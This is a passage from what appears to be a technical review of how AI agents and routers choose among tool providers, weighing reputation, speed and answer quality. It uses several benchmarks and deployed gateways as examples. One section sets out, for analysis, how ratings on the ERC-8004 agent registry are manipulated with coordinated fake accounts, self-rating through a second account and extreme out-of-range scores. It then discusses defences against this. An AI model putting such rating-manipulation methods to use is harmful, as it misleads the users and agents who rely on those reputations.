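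*ToolRobustBench* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide what caused a failure. It checks in turn whether the agent made a call, chose the right tool and supplied the right arguments, before looking at what happened when the tool ran. This works in a benchmark, where the researchers know the right tool and arguments. In live use, a router can detect a missing date but may not detect that the agent asked about the wrong city called Paris. Some cases are hard for people too, and the annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) had to discuss failures that could have come from either bad reasoning or an uninformative result.

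Pooling results from different agents could help here, because a fault that many of them encounter probably lies in the tool. None of these studies tests whether pooling works.

### Fake ratings

Pooled records give providers a reason to rate themselves. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a live decentralised system that lets anyone register an AI agent or rate one on a public blockchain. They collected more than 150,000 ratings from three blockchains, from the system's launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

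Researchers flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated because the money in their accounts came from a common source. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on one blockchain had no ratings left, as did 78% and 87% on the other two.

The system bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. One extra top rating, costing between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. The system also accepts ratings far outside the normal range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

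Limiting ratings to a fixed range, as Cairn does, prevents that last attack but not an attack that uses many fake raters. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, Cairn still worked when a clear minority of agents gave every other agent a zero. As that share approached half, it began to label nearly all the honest agents untrustworthy.

One defence is to count only ratings that come with proof of payment. We can't tell from Xiong and colleagues' data how well this would work, because at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of any interaction. Requiring proof of payment would also protect cheap tools only weakly. If a forecast costs $0.002, a provider's rival could buy 1,000 of them and submit 1,000 bad ratings for $2.

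Another reply is to give more weight to trusted raters. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of agents that rate one another's work. With a pool of 18 agents, the method solved 92.9% of a sample of programming problems, compared with 88.3% for the next best method. But the weak agents were models that the researchers had told to answer badly, not a group trying to manipulate the ratings. Also, if reputations run from 0 to 1, the formula gives the most trusted rater only about 2.7 times the weight of the least trusted, so three fake raters with the lowest reputation could outvote an honest one with the highest.

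*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, in which trust passes along links between agents and each link can carry only a fixed amount. An attacker can create a thousand fake agents that vouch for one another, but together they get no more trust than honest agents have extended to that part of the network. The limit also hinders new providers, because they too start without links to honest agents.

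### Services that change

Both RATED and Cairn give recent results more weight, so that an old record doesn't hide a new fault. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, and Cairn caught 95% of them before the simulation ended. Other agents then mostly stopped calling the faulty ones, whose bad ratings faded and whose scores drifted back towards 0.5. The other agents then started calling them again, got more wrong answers and gave them more bad ratings.

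That cycle exposes users to known bad tools again, but it also gives agents a chance to return to a repaired tool. RATED may not, because its discount depends on the number of calls rather than elapsed time. If nobody calls a weather service after an outage, its bad record stays the same. Chen and Liao's test couldn't reveal this problem, because their broken tools never recovered.

A shorter half-life also leaves less evidence. With Cairn's three-day half-life, a service that gets one rating a day never has more than the equivalent of about five fresh ratings, which is too few to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. A half-life of a month would allow about ten times as much evidence, but a service that broke yesterday would keep most of its good score.

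## Choosing between speed and answer quality

Ratings that build up over days don't help much when a service slows down for ten minutes. A router handles every call, so it can time each one and switch services when one slows down.

This suggests splitting the decision between the model and a router. The host shows the model one `get_forecast` tool instead of three, and the model decides only whether the request needs a forecast. The router then chooses one of the three weather services. The model never sees the services' names, descriptions or order, so these can't affect the choice. Someone must first build a common interface for the three services that handles any differences in their arguments.

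Many MCP gateways, which are programs that sit between agents and their MCP servers, leave the choice of provider to the model. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways. Four pass on the full list of tools and put the server's name in front of each tool's name, so the model still sees three weather tools. Two of those four also sort the list by server name, which puts the same providers near the top every time.

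### Priority lists and fallbacks

The simplest router follows a list. The operator ranks the providers, and the router sends every call to the first one unless it fails.

LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, a documentation page for an open-source gateway, gives a typical configuration for language models. The gateway retries a failed call three times and then tries the next option on the list. It stops waiting for any call that takes longer than ten seconds. If an option fails more than three times within 30 seconds, the gateway stops using it for the next 30 seconds.

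This handles outages well, but a provider that quickly returns a bad forecast stays at the top of the list. *ContinuityBench* (2026) notes that Portkey, another gateway, also defines reliability as uptime and successful delivery of a response.

A tool can report success without achieving what the user needed. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a large online marketplace that sends login codes through outside text-message companies. One of these companies could accept a message and report success even though the user never managed to log in. The marketplace had a backup company, but engineers had to notice the problem, diagnose it and move the traffic themselves.

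A priority list also works well only if the operator ranks the providers well. When Chu and colleagues simulated a list of ten providers during a sudden overload, the F1 score of the answers varied by 0.605 depending on the order of the list.

If several web search providers share one name in LiteLLM, the gateway picks one at random for each request, and its settings for favouring the fastest provider have no effect. Bad providers therefore get as many calls as good ones.

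### Scoring recent response times

Li, Du and Huang (2025), in *NetMCP*, use past response times to avoid a struggling server before a call fails. Their algorithm, SONAR, gives each server a network score:

network score = base score × (1 − high delay) × (1 − rising delay) × (1 − recent outages) × (1 − instability).

SONAR gives each server a base score from 0 to 1, which starts to fall once the delay exceeds the ideal range of 20–50 milliseconds (ms). It then multiplies this score by one minus each weighted penalty. For example, a server with a base score of 0.9 and weighted penalties of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 gets a network score of about 0.29. If the latest delay is 1,000 ms or more, SONAR treats the server as offline and sets its network score to −1. Finally, SONAR calls the tool with the highest weighted sum of network score and text match.

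The researchers tested SONAR on 15 servers with simulated delays. Five offered web search, using the same search program but differently worded descriptions. In the main test, each of these five had a different network condition, such as outages or unstable delays.

A router that matched only text kept choosing a server that was down because the server's description ranked first. The router failed on 91% to 96% of searches, with an average delay of about 900 ms. SONAR had no failures and an average delay of about 22 ms.

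Here, the text-only router sent requests to the wrong one of five identical tools because of how their descriptions were worded. Its failure rate depends heavily on the set-up, though, since it would have done much better if the outage had hit a server with a lower-ranked description.

The test can't show whether SONAR would find the most accurate server, because all five ran the same program. SONAR's formula doesn't measure accuracy either. Its cut-off would also make it treat DuckDuckGo as offline even when the service was working normally, because DuckDuckGo took more than two seconds on average in every condition of the speed test by Chu and colleagues.

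*JAUNT* (Li, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested a rule that shortlists tools whose text matches the request, then picks the fastest. For one simulated user, accuracy fell to 3%. Some of those failures probably came from choosing the wrong kind of tool, because the rule could pick any tool on the shortlist.

### When speed makes up for a bad answer

If providers differ in both speed and quality, the router has to decide how much delay a better answer is worth. A common method is a weighted sum. Let *u* be the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the delay as a share of the time budget, capped at 1. If *w* is the weight on quality, then

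score = *w* × *u* − (1 − *w*) × *d*.

Chu and colleagues show what can go wrong when *w* is 0.4. They compare the sum with a ratio, which divides quality by 1 plus the delay as a share of the budget:

| | Fast, nearly useless provider | Slow, good provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Delay | None | The whole budget |
| Weighted sum | 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.65 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.34 |
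| Ratio | 0.10 ÷ (1 + 0) = 0.10 | 0.65 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.325 |

The sum ranks the nearly useless provider first, and the ratio reverses the order. Under these weights, the slow provider could not rank first however good its answer was. A perfect answer that used the whole budget would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is lower than the score of 0 for an instant but worthless answer.

The ratio comes from counting the time each call takes. Suppose a call takes 1 + *d* units of time, where *d* is its delay as a share of the budget. In *T* units, a provider can handle *T* ÷ (1 + *d*) calls, each worth *u*, so its quality per unit of time is *u* ÷ (1 + *d*). A provider whose calls are worth nothing (*u* = 0) scores zero at any speed.

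Chu and colleagues prove that for every choice of weight, there are pairs of providers where the sum picks the faster, worse one and the ratio picks the better one. But a high weight on quality keeps this problem small. In the example above, the sum also ranks the good provider first if the weight on quality is over about 0.65. With a weight of 0.9, an instant provider can beat one that uses the whole budget only if its quality is less than about 0.11 lower.

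The ratio can also favour a mediocre provider. A delay equal to the whole budget only halves the score, so an instant provider scores higher than one that slow if its quality is more than half as high. For example, an instant provider with a quality of 0.40 scores 0.40, while the slow provider, with a quality of 0.65, scores 0.325. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.9 on quality reverses the ranking, giving the instant provider 0.36 and the slow one 0.485.

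Which ranking is better depends on how much the user minds waiting, so a single formula with fixed settings can't suit both patient and impatient users. Li simulates users with impatience ratings from 1 to 10. A user in an emergency gets a 10, and one who wants everything verified gets between 1 and 4.

### How the router learns

The score requires numbers that the router doesn't have when a request arrives, since it can't know how good an answer will be before it has one. The router designed by Chu and colleagues is a bandit algorithm that estimates them from earlier calls:

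1. It turns the request into a vector.
2. For each provider, it predicts the quality of the answer to this particular request, using a linear formula fitted to that provider's recent results.
3. It estimates each provider's current delay with a moving average that gives recent calls more weight. This estimate doesn't depend on the request, because an overload usually slows down the whole service.
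4. It calculates the ratio for each provider and adds a bonus for uncertainty, as RATED does.
5. It calls the provider with the highest total and measures the delay. A small language model then grades the answer from 0 to 1, and the router updates its estimates for that provider only.

The full formula is

total = predicted quality ÷ (1 + delay ÷ budget) + uncertainty ÷ (1 + gap),

where the gap is how far the provider's predicted quality falls below the best prediction. The gap reduces the bonus for providers that already look worse, so the router spends fewer calls on them. A slow provider doesn't lose any of its bonus for being slow, because it may be the only one with a good answer.

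Here is an example with invented numbers and a budget of 1,500 ms:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted quality | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Current delay | 750 ms | 150 ms |
| Ratio | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.49 |

B has the better ratio, but the router calls A because its estimate for A is less certain, which earns A a bonus. That bonus shrinks as the router collects more results. If A's answers are no better than predicted, B will soon rank higher.

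### What the tests found

Chu and colleagues collected every provider's answers in advance and simulated the delays. In some runs, one provider was suddenly overloaded and later recovered. In others, the overload moved from provider to provider, came in random bursts or built up gradually. Each run had 200 requests and a 1.5-second budget, and the researchers repeated it with 50 random seeds.

The main baseline was a load-aware bandit algorithm that uses a weighted sum and ignores the content of the request. The table shows four of the six tests.

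| Test | Router's answer quality | Router's average delay | Lead over the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search (Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo) | 0.583 F1 | 431 ms | 2.18 points |
| StrategyQA, with one very weak provider | 60.1% correct | 645 ms | 17.54 points |
| StrategyQA, with more similar providers | 0.624 F1 | 628 ms | 3.47 points |
| Language models of three sizes | 0.353 F1 | 977 ms | 8.89 points |

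In the other two tests, which involved finding relevant documents, the router scored about three points higher than the baseline and about half a point lower than a router that reads the request but uses a weighted sum.

On web search, the router answered 97.9% of requests within the budget. It was about 100 ms slower than the baseline, but its answers were better. It gained 4.42 points on the 106 questions where the best provider was clearly ahead and almost nothing on the 85 where the top two tied, as expected of a router that sends questions to the right provider.

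StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Two of the providers were language models that answered 64.3% and 52.0% of the questions correctly. The third, based on a DuckDuckGo search, answered 12.3% correctly. Random guessing would get about half right, so the search presumably often gave no usable answer. But it was fast, and the baseline called it so often that accuracy fell to between 41% and 46% in the three load patterns with published results. The new router scored between 58% and 63%.

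Always using the best provider was even more accurate, at 63% to 66%, but the average delay was 1,238 ms and only 70% of answers arrived within the budget, compared with 90% for the router. Someone who can wait an extra 0.6 seconds would get more correct answers by always using the best provider.

### How much the ratio contributes

The lead of 17.54 points makes the ratio look more important than it is. When Chu and colleagues raised the baseline's weight on quality to 0.9, the baseline got 56.5% of the StrategyQA questions right, and the router's lead shrank to about 3.3 points. A weighted sum that also accounted for the request got 58.9%, less than one point behind the router. On web search, the same method scored 0.581 and the router scored 0.583. They tried no weight above 0.9, so a higher one might have closed the gap.

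The ratio's main practical advantage may be that it needs less tuning. An operator still has to set a time budget, but changing it from 750 ms to 3,000 ms on web search altered F1 by at most 0.29 points and hardly changed the average delay. The budget therefore doesn't have to be precise, but in this test it also gave the operator almost no control over the balance between speed and quality.

The simulated delays also matter. DuckDuckGo was the fast, weak search provider in the simulation but the slowest of the three in the live speed test, so an operator would have had little reason to choose it for speed. When the researchers replayed the search test with the delays they had measured, the router scored 0.582 and the baseline 0.581, so the choice of formula barely mattered. Both still scored about four points higher than always using one fixed provider, so adapting to load helped.

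The only live test with an agent used 30 questions and the real search services. The router scored 0.369, and always using Tavily scored 0.368. The router had little to gain because Tavily was so consistently the best choice. Thirty questions are also too few to detect a small improvement.

A plain fallback did better than the router in one simulated outage. Brave, the stronger of two search providers, failed halfway through a set of 100 questions:

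| | Agent can switch provider itself | Agent can't switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always call Brave first | 0.400 F1 | 0.134 F1 |
| Load-aware baseline | 0.295 F1 | 0.261 F1 |
| Router | 0.304 F1 | 0.254 F1 |

The router helped only when the agent had no fallback. A likely reason is that it kept sending some questions to DuckDuckGo while Brave was still working. If one provider is clearly best and failures are visible, a priority list may be all an operator needs.

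Finally, the router depends on the model that grades the answers, which has only about one billion parameters. Chu and colleagues trained a similar router on this model's grades and another on grades from a model with 30 billion parameters. The router trained on the small model's grades reached 88% to 98% of the other router's F1. That is encouraging, but the test covered only Brave and DuckDuckGo, and Brave was usually better. The result also doesn't show how well the small model would grade plausible but false answers.

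### Setting a minimum before comparing speed

Much of the StrategyQA gain came from avoiding one terrible provider. An operator can do that with a simpler rule, in which the router first excludes any provider below a minimum quality and then weighs speed against quality among the rest. With a minimum of 0.3, the router would exclude the nearly useless provider in the earlier example before computing the weighted sum.

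The marketplace that sends login codes now uses a rule of this kind. Sundar and Morabia describe a router that first removes any text-message company that doesn't serve the user's region, has used up its quota or fails another basic check. It then ranks the others by a weighted sum:

- 40% for how often users complete the login
- 25% for speed
- 15% for cost
- 10% for recent incidents
- 10% for how much recent data the router has

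A company's low price or speed can't make up for a failed check. The router gives the most weight to whether the user logged in. It gets that result from the login system, so it doesn't need a language model to estimate it.

Users completed 92.0% of verifications in a 15-minute window before the change and 95.8% in one after it. Response time for the slowest 5% of requests fell from 380 ms to 290 ms. The windows were 40 days apart and the researchers chose them as representative, so something other than the router may explain part of the improvement.

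During an outage, the router kept sending 3% of messages to the failing company to find out when it had recovered.

OpenRouter, which sells access to language models hosted by many companies, ranks hosts without using a combined score. According to *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), it checks each model's hosts about every five minutes for speed, how often their tool calls are badly formed, and their scores on standard tests. Hosts that do much worse than others offering the same model go to the back of the list, and the rest keep their previous order, which takes price into account. New hosts go in the middle until there is enough data to judge them.

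Under the new system, GLM-5's rate of badly formed tool calls fell from about 8% to about 1%. DeepSeek V3.2's score on a customer-service test rose from 69% to 74%. These are the company's own figures from the first few days.

The standard tests can catch errors that the other two signals miss, because a fast and correctly formed tool call can still be the wrong one. OpenRouter's documentation, *Auto Exacto*, says that a host's score counts only after the host has been tested on at least 50 science questions or 45 customer-service tasks. The same approach could work for tools, for example by regularly testing 50 forecasts from each weather service.

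A router can judge providers by comparing them with one another only if there are enough of them to show what normal performance is. If there are only three weather services and two are bad, the good one will look like the exception. In that case a fixed minimum would work better, such as requiring 85% of forecasts to be within 2°C of the actual temperature.
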